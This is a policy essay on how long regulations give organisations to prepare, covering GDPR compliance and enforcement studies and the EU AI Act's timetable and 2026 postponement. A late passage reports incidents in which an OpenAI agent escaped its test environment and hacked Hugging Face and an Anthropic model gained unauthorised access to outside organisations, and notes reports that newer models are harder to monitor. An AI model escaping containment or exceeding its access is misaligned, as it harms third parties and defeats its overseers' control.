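More notice would hardly have helped these developers, because they already had to get consent for most tracking. The ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on electronic communications, had required it since a 2009 amendment, and the GDPR made the standard of consent stricter. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) cites a study that followed websites under the older rule for four years. The study found that 49% placed cookies (small files that let a site or tracker recognise a browser)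 before they had consent, and that the share of sites in breach stayed constant throughout.

### Answers to people who asked for their data

The 1995 directive already gave people the right to a copy of their personal data. Herrmann and Lindemann (2016), in *Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure*, tested this right by contacting the vendors of 150 apps and the owners of 120 websites popular in Germany. Fewer than half of their requests for data received a satisfactory answer.

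The same two researchers and a colleague later sent three rounds of data access requests to the vendors of 225 apps, in 2015, 2018 and 2019. The share of acceptable answers fell from 53% in 2018 to 41% in 2019, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Computer Scientists on Undercover Mission* (2020). An answer counted as acceptable if the vendor sent the data or credibly explained that it no longer held them. About three-quarters of vendors did not verify the requester's identity, and one sent the researchers another person's sensitive data. Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020), in *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?*, had not expected the decline. They expect poor results to continue as long as vendors take requests by email and process them by hand. Extra attention around the deadline may also have made 2018 an unusually good year.

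Tracking companies did little better. *The Unwanted Sharing Economy* (2018) describes data access requests sent to 38 of them on 20 June 2018, less than four weeks after the GDPR began to apply, and a second round in September. The *Study on Subject Data Access in Online Advertising After the GDPR* reports that only 21 of the 38 disclosed information within the required time and 13 sent a copy of the data.

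*Needle in the Haystack* (Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel, 2023) found that five years after the deadline, some websites still compiled their answers to personal data requests by hand, which meant longer waits, and a few sent no data at all. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) compared what major online services sent in November 2018 and November 2023. The quality varied, and none of the services met every requirement, though the companies had ample money and engineers.

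Two years seems to have been enough time to rewrite a privacy policy. It is doubtful that it was too little to build a system for answering requests, because some companies that could not answer properly in 2018 were still doing the work by hand five years later, even though the law already bound them. A longer lead time would probably have helped organisations that started early and ran into old databases, but nobody has measured how many there were. Sites did so much of the visible work on policies and vendor lists in the final weeks or days that the second year of notice seems to have added little for those tasks. A direct test would have to compare the GDPR with a similar law that gave less notice, and none of these studies did that.

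### Cookie banners that let people refuse

Under the GDPR, refusing consent should be as easy as giving it. A cookie banner with an "accept" button and no way to refuse breaks that rule, and software can detect it. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used this test to measure compliance over six years.

The researchers reconstructed past versions of websites using saved pages from the HTTP Archive, which records each month how millions of pages load, and filled gaps with files from the Internet Archive. A browser then opened each page using only the saved files, and a program located the banner and classified its buttons. They repeated this at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024 for 11,364 sites, all with national addresses such as .fr or .de, from the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

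The program found a banner on 2,479 sites throughout the period. In September 2018, four months after the GDPR began to apply, 73 of these sites (2.94%) offered both an accept and a reject option. By September 2024, 760 (30.66%) did. The share grew fastest in 2022 and the first nine months of 2024. The two-year lead time therefore produced almost no compliance on this point, and much of the improvement came more than three and a half years after the deadline.

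In a manual check of 500 sites, the method detected only 53.2% of the banners a person could see, partly because the archives lack some of the files that make banners appear. Dimova and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound. That is certainly right for the number of banners, but the percentage with a reject option is too low only if the missed banners were more likely to have one. They probably were, because many came from companies that sell ready-made consent software. In 2024, about half of the sites using the two most popular products offered a reject option, compared with 27% of sites with their own banner. The true percentage for 2024 was therefore probably above 30.66%.

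The test is also lenient, because a site can pass even if its reject option appears only in a second menu or it ignores the user's choice. Nouwens and colleagues found similarly little compliance in an earlier study of British sites. Only 11.8% of the 680 consent pop-ups they examined in September 2019 met the minimum requirements they had derived from European law.

### Regulators' activity and compliance

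Dimova and colleagues then compared 23 countries to see whether sites complied more where the data protection authority was more active. They noted whether each authority had published guidance on banners, and counted cookie cases in a public wiki run by noyb, a privacy campaign group. Compliance had a correlation of 0.62 with guidance and 0.42 with the number of cases, so guidance alone can account for about 38% of the variation between countries, and the number of cases alone for about 18%. The correlation with cases is only just statistically significant by the usual test (p = 0.046).

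The table shows some of the countries behind these figures. The average share of banners with a reject option was 31.9%.

| Country | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 | Cookie cases | Fines | Guidance published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 60.6% | 15 | None listed | 2020 |
| Spain | 43.2% | 74 | €37 million | 2019, 2020, 2023 |
| Slovakia | 42.7% | None listed | None listed | None listed |
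| France | 42.0% | 43 | €645 million | 2020 |
| Netherlands | 25.8% | 14 | €1.2 million | 2019 |
| Greece | 20.7% | 4 | €0.4 million | 2020 |
| Lithuania | 14.1% | None listed | None listed | None listed |

Slovakia matches Spain despite having no listed cases, and the Netherlands is below average although its authority was among the first to publish guidance. Dimova and colleagues suggest that Slovak sites may have responded to enforcement elsewhere. If so, the correlation understates the effect of enforcement, because enforcement also affects the comparison countries.

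Other factors could inflate the correlation. A country whose people care about privacy may have both a vigorous authority and websites that would have complied anyway. Larger or richer countries may have better-funded authorities and more professional websites. Austria had one of the highest average rates over the six years, but its guidance appeared only in 2023, so the guidance cannot explain most of its lead. The wiki may also cover some countries more thoroughly than others. Dimova and colleagues acknowledge that factors such as national attitudes and reputational risk probably matter, but they did not try to separate their effects.

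### France's guidance and fines

Events within one country are better evidence, because the country's attitude to privacy changes little from year to year. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, issued a recommendation on cookies in 2013, and the GDPR made part of it obsolete. The CNIL adopted new guidelines in July 2019, according to its press release (CNIL (2020)). Dimova and colleagues date the recommendation that followed to January 2020, but the CNIL's *Projet de recommandation cookies et autres traceurs* (2020) was only a draft. The final text came on 1 October 2020, more than two years after the GDPR began to apply. The CNIL then gave sites a grace period until 31 March 2021 before it would enforce the new rules, although the duty to obtain valid consent already applied.

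There was no visible jump in reject options on French sites after the January 2020 draft or after the grace period ended. On 31 December 2021 the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies on their sites was harder than accepting them. By March 2022, 16.08% more French sites in the sample had become compliant. Google announced a new banner in April. By September, another 21.69% of sites had become compliant.

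The timing and subject of the fines suggest that they caused the jump, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Only 81 French sites showed a banner throughout, so each jump amounts to a dozen or two sites. One of the researchers also works for the CNIL, which has an interest in the result. French sites were under other pressure too. According to the CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023), it had checked 125 sites online after the grace period and issued 94 orders to comply, the last batch in the same month as the fines. Compliance was also rising in other countries in 2022.

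The same CNIL evaluation suggests that some sites may have changed their practices before the fines. From January 2021 to August 2022, it counted third-party cookies (those set by companies other than the site itself) on the 1,000 most popular sites in France before visitors had made any choice. The share of sites setting more than six fell from 24% to 12%, and the share setting none rose from 20% to 29%. The grace period ended and the fines were issued between those dates, so the figures can't show which mattered more. The study of banners would also have missed the change at any site that stopped setting cookies early in 2021 without adding a reject button.

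In the comparison between countries, compliance was linked more strongly to guidance than to cases, but French sites hardly reacted to guidance until fines followed. Both findings could hold if guidance makes later enforcement credible, because a site can no longer claim that the rule was unclear, or if active authorities simply tend to publish guidance. Fines did not permanently bring the companies that received them into compliance. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google another €325 million under the same action plan, and the retailer Shein €150 million, according to the CNIL's page *Cookies and tracking devices*.

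The clearest evidence that outside pressure changed behaviour comes from a campaign that involved no fine. In May 2021 noyb wrote to about 500 websites that used the consent software OneTrust, told them what was wrong with their banners and threatened formal complaints. Dimova and colleagues report that 42% of the sites had fixed their problems by August. But noyb still filed 422 formal complaints that month, so the 42% probably counts individual faults, not whole sites. Even so, owners who had left their banners unchanged for three years corrected many of the faults within three months of receiving a letter, far faster than sites in general were improving. Among all OneTrust users in the sample, the share with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022, after a second round of complaints. The French fines came during the same period, and nobody has separated their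 effect from that of the complaints.

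## How long GDPR enforcement took to arrive

The French cookie fines and noyb's letters came at least three years after the GDPR began to apply. Governments and regulators had the same two years to prepare as companies did, and most governments also missed the deadline.

### National laws

The GDPR applied directly, but each member state still had to set up its data protection authority under the new rules, set penalties for breaches that the GDPR's fines do not cover, and reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. States could also make their own rules in more than 50 areas, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Slovenia*. For example, they could choose the age, between 13 and 16, at which a child can consent to an online service using their data.

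In January 2018, four months before the deadline, only two of the 28 member states had adapted their laws, according to The Register's *EU bods up GDPR ante* (2018). By 14 May, only Austria, Germany, Slovakia and Sweden had done so (Agence Europe's *Only four countries ready for imminent implementation of data protection regulation*). A week later, Decision Marketing's *Four days until GDPR D-Day* listed seven, adding France, Croatia and the Netherlands. At least six others, including the UK, Spain and Italy, promised laws by early June, and eight, including Belgium and Greece, were much further behind. About 20 of the 28 therefore probably missed the deadline.

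Old national laws stayed in force where nothing had replaced them, and they sometimes clashed with the GDPR, as Meyer pointed out that week in *GDPR implementation bills*. Companies in those countries were a little like American auditors waiting for their standard in 2004, since some of the rules they had to follow were not final. But the duties that gave organisations the most trouble, such as tracing data, answering requests and reporting breaches, were in the GDPR itself, so late national laws are a poor excuse for missing them.

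By June 2020 every member state except Slovenia had adopted a new data protection law or adapted its old one. The Commission later sent Slovenia a reasoned opinion, the last formal step before it can take a government to court. Because Slovenia had not reformed its law, its data protection authority could not use all the GDPR's corrective powers (Digital Watch's *Commission urges Slovenia to fulfil its obligations under the GDPR*). Slovenia's parliament passed the new law in December 2022, and it took effect on 26 January 2023, four years and eight months late (Recording Law's *Slovenia Data Privacy Laws*).

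### Staff and money

The European Commission's June 2020 staff paper gives each authority's staff and budget for 2019 and their growth since 2016. The 2016 staff numbers below are calculated from those growth rates, so they are approximate.

| Authority | Staff, 2016 | Staff, 2019 | Budget, 2019 | Budget growth since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 52 | 140 | €15.2 million | 223% |
| Luxembourg | 19 | 43 | €5.4 million | 165% |
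| Netherlands | 73 | 179 | €18.6 million | 130% |
| Germany (18 authorities) | 584 | 888 | €76.6 million | 48% |
| France | 197 | 215 | €18.5 million | −2% |
| Greece | 39 | 33 | €2.8 million | 38% |
| All authorities | 2,090 | 2,966 | €249.1 million | 49% |

These totals include Norway and Iceland, which also apply the GDPR. The authorities were still recruiting well after the deadline, and expected to have 3,372 staff in 2020. Staff numbers fell in Greece, Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and some authorities lost data protection experts to private companies that offered better conditions. Among the countries that matter most here, where the largest technology companies have their European headquarters, the authorities in Ireland and Luxembourg grew fastest, from almost nothing.

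The European Commission's first formal review of the GDPR, *Data protection as a pillar of citizens' empowerment* (2020), called the data protection authorities' resources uneven and "not yet satisfactory overall". Its *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) found that all but two authorities had gained staff since 2020, and that Ireland's staff had grown by 79%, but only five authorities considered their staffing adequate. Authorities have an interest in asking for more money, but their workload was heavy. Together they received over 100,000 complaints a year, and the GDPR obliges them to handle every one. Several said that trivial complaints left them too little time for investigations of their own.

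### One lead authority for each company

A company that processes data in several member states deals mainly with one authority, the one in the country where it has its main establishment. This lead authority investigates and must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, such as those in countries where the company has an office or where people have complained. Any of them can raise a formal objection. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the heads of all the national authorities, issues a decision that binds the lead authority.

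The rule spares companies from answering to 27 regulators, but it concentrates the hardest cases in a few small offices. By the end of 2019, Ireland had led 127 cross-border cases, Germany 92, Luxembourg 87, France 64 and the Netherlands 45. Lead authorities across the EU had produced 141 draft decisions by then, 79 of which had become final. These five countries alone had led 415 cases, so at most about a third of all cross-border cases had reached a draft decision.

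Cases against the largest companies took longer. On 22 May 2020, three days short of two years after the GDPR began to apply, the Irish authority circulated a draft decision on Twitter's handling of a data breach. It was still preparing a draft on WhatsApp.

The case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took more than four and a half years. According to *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025), a student paper from Stanford Law School, Meta changed its terms of service shortly before the deadline to make its contract with users, rather than their consent, the legal basis for personalised advertising. The Irish authority accepted that argument in its draft decision. Other authorities objected that this would reduce the GDPR to a formality, and the Board overruled the Irish position. In January 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €390 million, about 25 times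 the authority's 2019 budget.

The authorities disagreed about what the law meant, so a shortage of staff cannot be the only reason for the delay. Both Commission reviews also attribute it partly to procedure. National laws differed on which complaints an authority could accept, when a company had the right to be heard and whether the authority had a deadline. The authorities also disagreed on what counted as a "draft decision". The GDPR allows them to investigate jointly, which might have exposed disagreements sooner, but they had started no joint operations by early 2020 and only five by the time of the second review.

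Most complaints never involve any of this. The median time to close a complaint ranged from one month in Denmark to twelve months in the slowest country, and was three months in Ireland. These medians mostly reflect simple cases, such as a shop that ignored a request to delete an account, so the Irish figure doesn't show how long a case against a large company takes. The AI Act avoids the lead-authority arrangement for general-purpose AI models because the EU's AI Office alone enforces the rules for them, as Zhou notes.

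### The first fines and their growth

The 785 or so fines of the first 18 months were mostly small. The Commission's staff paper gives six examples:

| Country | Recipient | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| France | Google | €50 million |
| Austria | Postal service | €18 million |
| Germany | Real estate company | €14.5 million |
| Spain | LaLiga, the football league | €250,000 |
| Poland | Data broker | €220,000 |
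| Greece | Recipient not named | €200,000 |

All but a few data protection authorities had issued GDPR fines by 2020, and courts were still reviewing several of those fines that year. Google's fine concerned how it obtained users' consent.

By the second review, authorities had issued more than 6,680 fines, worth about €4.2 billion. The reviews give only running totals, so growth by year can only be estimated. Authorities issued about 44 fines a month in the first 18 months and between 105 and 125 a month after that, so the pace more than doubled. The lower figure assumes the later total runs to the review's publication in July 2024, and the higher one assumes it stops in November 2023, like the review's other case figures.

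The total value of fines grew much faster than their number. Ireland imposed €2.8 billion and Luxembourg €746 million, together about 84% of the total. Germany and Spain issued more than half of all the fines (2,106 and 1,596). Outside Ireland and Luxembourg, the average fine was around €100,000. France's total of €131 million excludes its cookie fines, one of which, against Google in 2021, was larger than that total, because they were imposed under the ePrivacy Directive rather than the GDPR.

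Besides issuing fines, authorities can order organisations to bring their processing into line with the GDPR. By late 2019, 27 authorities had issued such orders and 22 had issued fines. Use of these powers varied widely by country. In 2022, German authorities issued 3,261 decisions imposing corrective measures, compared with 22 in Luxembourg and 17 in the Netherlands. Companies could also delay the outcome by going to court. In Romania they challenged all 26 decisions that found a breach. Challenges succeeded most often in Belgium, where 39% did.

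### A deadline for the regulators

In July 2023 the Commission proposed a law to speed up cross-border cases. Parliament and the member states agreed on it in June 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*, and adopted it that November. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) sets a time limit for almost every step:

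| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Authority that receives a complaint passes it to the presumed lead authority | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority confirms that the case is its own | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months from confirmation |
| Lead authority submits a draft decision, simple case | 12 months from confirmation |
| Lead authority submits a draft decision, other cases | 15 months from confirmation, extendable once by up to 12 |
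| Lead authority adopts the final decision, if nobody objects | 1 month after the period for objections ends |

The summary of key issues is probably the most useful change. In the Meta case, the authorities disputed the central legal question once a draft existed. Under the new rules, they must discuss a case's scope and main legal issues within months of its start. If they cannot agree on the scope of a complaint, the Board decides.

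The regulation provides no penalty for an authority that misses a time limit, and a late decision remains valid. A court may, however, take the delay into account when a complainant argues that the authority has failed to handle the case. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, another authority that had warned of an urgent need to act may take temporary measures in its own country.

The regulation applies from 2 April 2027, and its time limits cover only complaints lodged and investigations opened after that date. A complaint lodged that April could wait until about October 2028 for a draft decision, or October 2029 with the extension, without any regulator missing a deadline. The EU gave its regulators 16 months to prepare for these limits, which take effect nearly nine years after companies had to comply with the GDPR.

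### What companies did with the delay

In June 2018 two Brussels lawyers, Dhont and Cuyvers (2018), warned businesses that nothing now prevented authorities from acting, and advised them to "continue to work toward a compliance strategy". The advice implied that many companies had not finished and that it was still worth doing so. On this view, slow enforcement was an unofficial grace period. Consistent with this, several authorities set up help lines and toolkits for businesses, and companies welcomed their pragmatism. A company halfway through cleaning up its old databases in May 2018 could have finished a year later with little risk of a fine.

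Surveys, tests of app vendors and scans of websites found little or no improvement in compliance in the first year or so, which suggests that companies generally did not use the years of little enforcement to comply. The evidence from websites fits the less charitable view that companies learned there were few consequences for missing the deadline. Adding a reject button takes days, so website owners who left one out did not need more time, and many French owners acted only after the CNIL's fines.

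Companies that complied late risked a fine, and authorities issued hundreds in the first 18 months. But authorities received more than 100,000 complaints a year and issued roughly one fine for every 80, and fines outside Ireland and Luxembourg were usually modest. Zhou concludes that deterrence was limited. Authorities told the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency that large fines had led private companies to "take data protection seriously". Both can be true, since most of the large fines came years after the deadline.

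Meta fits neither account well. It had finished preparing by 2022, and it did not simply ignore the law, because its own regulator at first accepted its legal argument. While the case continued, other companies had no final ruling on whether they could use the same argument. Guidance was also slow. The Board issued guidelines on the right of access in 2022, four years after companies had to start answering requests, and by 2024 it had still not issued the guidelines on scientific research that the Commission had asked for in 2020. For companies whose practice depended on an open legal question, the delay was more like the wait for auditing standards under Section 404 than a grace period.

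The years of little enforcement also had no end date, which is what makes a declared grace period useful. Under the CNIL's grace period for cookies, a site owner knew when checks would begin. An ordinary company could not know when an authority would check its data deletion or vendor contracts, so it had no enforcement date to work toward. Slow enforcement probably helped the companies that were already working hard on compliance in 2018 and reduced the pressure on the rest. No study followed the same companies through those years, so the size of each group is unknown.

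## The EU AI Act's timetable and its postponement

Unlike the GDPR, the EU's AI Act has a declared grace period. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, had to meet their duties from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. The Act also phases in different kinds of duty on separate dates. In July 2026, a new law postponed many of the rules on high-risk AI systems by 16 months, six days before they were due to apply. The dates for frontier developers' rules did not change.

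### The original timetable

Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the original dates below come from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, which reproduces the Act's first timetable. The new dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed that timetable. Lead times run from 13 June 2024 and are rounded to the nearest month.

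| Duty | Original date | Lead time | Date now | Lead time now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | 8 months | Unchanged | 8 months |
| General-purpose models, new | 2 August 2025 | 14 months | Unchanged | 14 months |
| Fines for breaches of those duties | 2 August 2026 | 26 months | Unchanged | 26 months |
| General-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 38 months | Unchanged | 38 months |
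| High-risk systems, stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | 26 months | 2 December 2027 | 42 months |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 38 months | 2 August 2028 | 50 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, systems already on the market in August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 26 months | 2 December 2026 | 30 months |

The bans cover practices such as manipulating people or unfairly scoring them. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks or loss of human control.

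High-risk systems are a separate category based on how people use the AI. Stand-alone high-risk systems include software for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The others are safety components in products the EU already regulates, such as toys or medical devices. Makers of stand-alone systems originally had a lead time of 26 months, almost the same as the GDPR's 25.

*AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* (Stieffatre) describes the extra two years for older general-purpose models as time for suppliers to adapt them. The extension probably matters little for the most advanced models, because frontier developers replace their models within months, and any model that benefits will be at least two years old when its duties begin.

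### What arrived late

The table below lists what companies needed from public bodies before they could comply with confidence, and those bodies missed every due date. The Act set these dates, except the one for standards, which the Commission set in its 2023 request to the European standards organisations.

| What companies needed | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | 30 April 2025 | Full set might not be ready before December 2026 |
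| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Appeared on 10 July 2025 |
| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | By March 2026, eight member states had notified a contact point |
| Guidance on reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 August 2025 | Still in preparation in November 2025 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Still a draft when enforcement began in August 2026 |

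The standards were the most important item for high-risk systems. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the EU commissions, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The original schedule sensibly called for the standards by April 2025, which would have given companies 15 months to apply them. That is three times as long as larger American companies had between their first auditing standard and the Section 404 deadline. But MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the committee drafting the standards indicated the full set might not be ready before December 2026, four months after the duties were due to start.

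The European Commission was also behind with its own work. In November 2025, less than nine months before the deadline, its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) listed twelve sets of guidelines still in preparation. They covered basic matters such as the high-risk requirements and how much a company can modify a system before it counts as new. The guidelines on classification, which tell a company whether the rules cover its product, were still listed as a draft in the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

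National governments were late, as they had been under the GDPR, when about 20 of 28 missed the deadline for adapting their laws. Seven months after all 27 were due to notify the Commission of their contact points, only eight had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The true position was perhaps a little better, because some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority without telling the Commission. Governments were also supposed to open at least one regulatory sandbox each, a supervised setting for testing AI, by August 2026, but the 2026 law gave them another year.

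### How fixed dates replaced a trigger

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules without setting a single new date. According to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a research briefing for the European Parliament, the rules would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and to AI in regulated products 12 months after. If the confirmation never came, they would have applied from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

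A trigger guarantees companies some time between receiving the instructions and having to comply, which the SEC's fixed dates for Section 404 did not. But the Commission would have had to decide when the available measures were "adequate", and nobody could predict when it would. The law firm William Fry's client summary, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), noted this uncertainty and advised clients to keep preparing for August 2026 because the proposal might not pass.

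The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs five days later, by 101 votes to 9. Both replaced the trigger with fixed dates. Both were concerned that companies would not know when the rules took effect, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for the two fixed dates that became law. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the rules tied to the standards instead, and two telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place.

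The fixed dates are the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so the trigger could only have made the rules apply sooner. If the standards had arrived in December 2026 and the Commission had confirmed them at once, the rules would have applied to stand-alone systems in June 2027 and to products in December 2027. The fixed dates are six and eight months later, respectively. They give companies certainty, but the people the rules protect may have to wait longer.

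Fixed dates also leave part of the original problem unsolved, because the duties will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. In the recitals, the legislators told the Commission to have supporting measures in place "in due time", but there is no penalty if it doesn't. They set firm dates for some guidance, though one is rather late. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to explain how companies should plan their monitoring of high-risk systems after sale, three months before the duty reaches stand-alone systems. It has moved earlier on other work. In November 2026 it published a draft template for assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights, more than a year before certain users of high-risk systems will need it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

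Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the 2 August deadline it postponed. Companies could guess the outcome from March, when the Council and Parliament's committees had settled on the same dates, but a cautious company still had to prepare for the original deadline until late July.

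The same law also set some short deadlines. From 2 December 2026, less than five months after its signature, it bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that systems already on the market get no exemption. For marking AI-generated content, the Commission and the Council wanted to give existing systems six months, the committees wanted three, and the final law gives four.

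### The case for and against the delay

Businesses argued that they had no standards to follow. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, blamed "missing standards and guidance" in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026). It wanted the timing settled first so that legislators could consider the rest of the Act without time pressure. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a company could have complied without them, but it would have had to interpret the law's general requirements itself, defend that interpretation to a regulator, and perhaps redo the work when the standard appeared. The lack of standards is a good reason to expect higher costs but a weaker reason to think compliance was impossible.

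Some systems also need a certificate from an outside assessor designated by a member state. Without access to one, even a well-prepared company cannot lawfully sell its system. This is a strong argument for postponement, but it applies to few of the systems that were due to comply in August 2026. The only stand-alone systems in the new law's list of assessor categories are biometric ones, such as software that identifies people remotely. Regulated products already had another year under the original timetable. The new law also lets assessors already approved under certain product safety laws examine AI systems for 18 months, under certain conditions, which addresses part of the shortage of assessors.

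Consumer and civil liberties groups opposed the delay. Niestadt records objections from BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which called the package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". They are concerned that someone treated unfairly by a hiring or credit system in 2027 will lack protections that the EU had promised for August 2026. The GDPR and anti-discrimination law still apply.

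The delay also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The legislators made clear that one unit sold before the date exempts every later unit of the same model. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to put systems on the market under the old rules, and a reason to release them before the new date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. That deadline was already in the original Act, although Cooley lists it as new.

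Postponement also rewards companies that did little. A company that had paid to be ready by August 2026 gained nothing from the extra time, while a competitor that had waited saved or deferred the expense. Small American companies learned from the repeated Section 404 extensions that they could benefit from waiting, and European companies could learn the same. The EU made that a little less likely by choosing fixed dates and moving them once. It is too early to know whether companies expect the new dates to hold.

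The Commission estimated that the new timetable for high-risk rules would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because, it said, the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. Parliament and the Council then chose a different option, which rather undermines the claim that there were none worth comparing. The estimate also covers only companies' savings and leaves out any harm to the people affected. The Commission conceded that its original estimates of compliance costs, which put the maximum at €10,000 per company, might have been too low. The SEC's $91,000 estimate for Sarbanes-Oxley had also been too low.

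The evidence that companies could not be ready came mostly from consultations, where companies had an interest in asking for more time. According to Niestadt, several business representatives wanted a new timetable, while campaign groups and members of the public disputed the need for one. Small and medium-sized firms mostly asked for guidance and support tools instead of changes to the law. On balance, the late standards and guidelines justified some delay, because companies would otherwise have suffered for public bodies' lateness. They justify the length of the delay less well, and do not justify the wider exemption for systems sold in the meantime.

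### The code of practice and who signed it

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, although the code of practice that sets out how developers can meet them was also late. It appeared ten weeks after its deadline, 23 days before the duties applied. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting developers and others. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last concerns only the most advanced models.

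Signing the code is voluntary. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* says signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. It counted more than 25 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

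A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. Meta had the same duties as Google on 2 August 2025, but it had to show in its own way that it met them. Signing also does not prove compliance. In the 2026 law, the legislators noted that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. The list of signatories is therefore better evidence of which developers were willing to be judged by the code than of which had done the work needed to comply.

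The Commission could keep this date because the first year carried no fines. Stieffatre reports that signatories were to have time to put the code into practice. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, used the year to talk to developers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, calls the office's approach that year "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems when the instructions came late, but it kept the date for general-purpose models and relied on the grace period. Developers therefore had the duties, and could start learning how to meet them, a year before they risked a penalty.

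### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and require a developer to reduce risks. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). According to the European Commission, the office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and can draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists.

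It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports. They went to more than 30 companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. One set concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and the other concerned copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of the AI Office's voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* confirms the subjects, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives the number of companies only as dozens.

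The letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, the 2026 law uses that phrase to mean a request that a company may decline, although it can be fined for a false answer. But these letters concerned models, which fall under a different article, and according to the Spanish blog they came with a threat of fines. It is unclear whether a developer could safely have ignored one.

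Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

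*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Uuk reports that the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic in November to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

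By late November the AI Office had evidently gone no further than requesting information. That month, in an open letter to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments meet, three civil society groups called for full enforcement, escalating from information requests to model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter. The groups also complained that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

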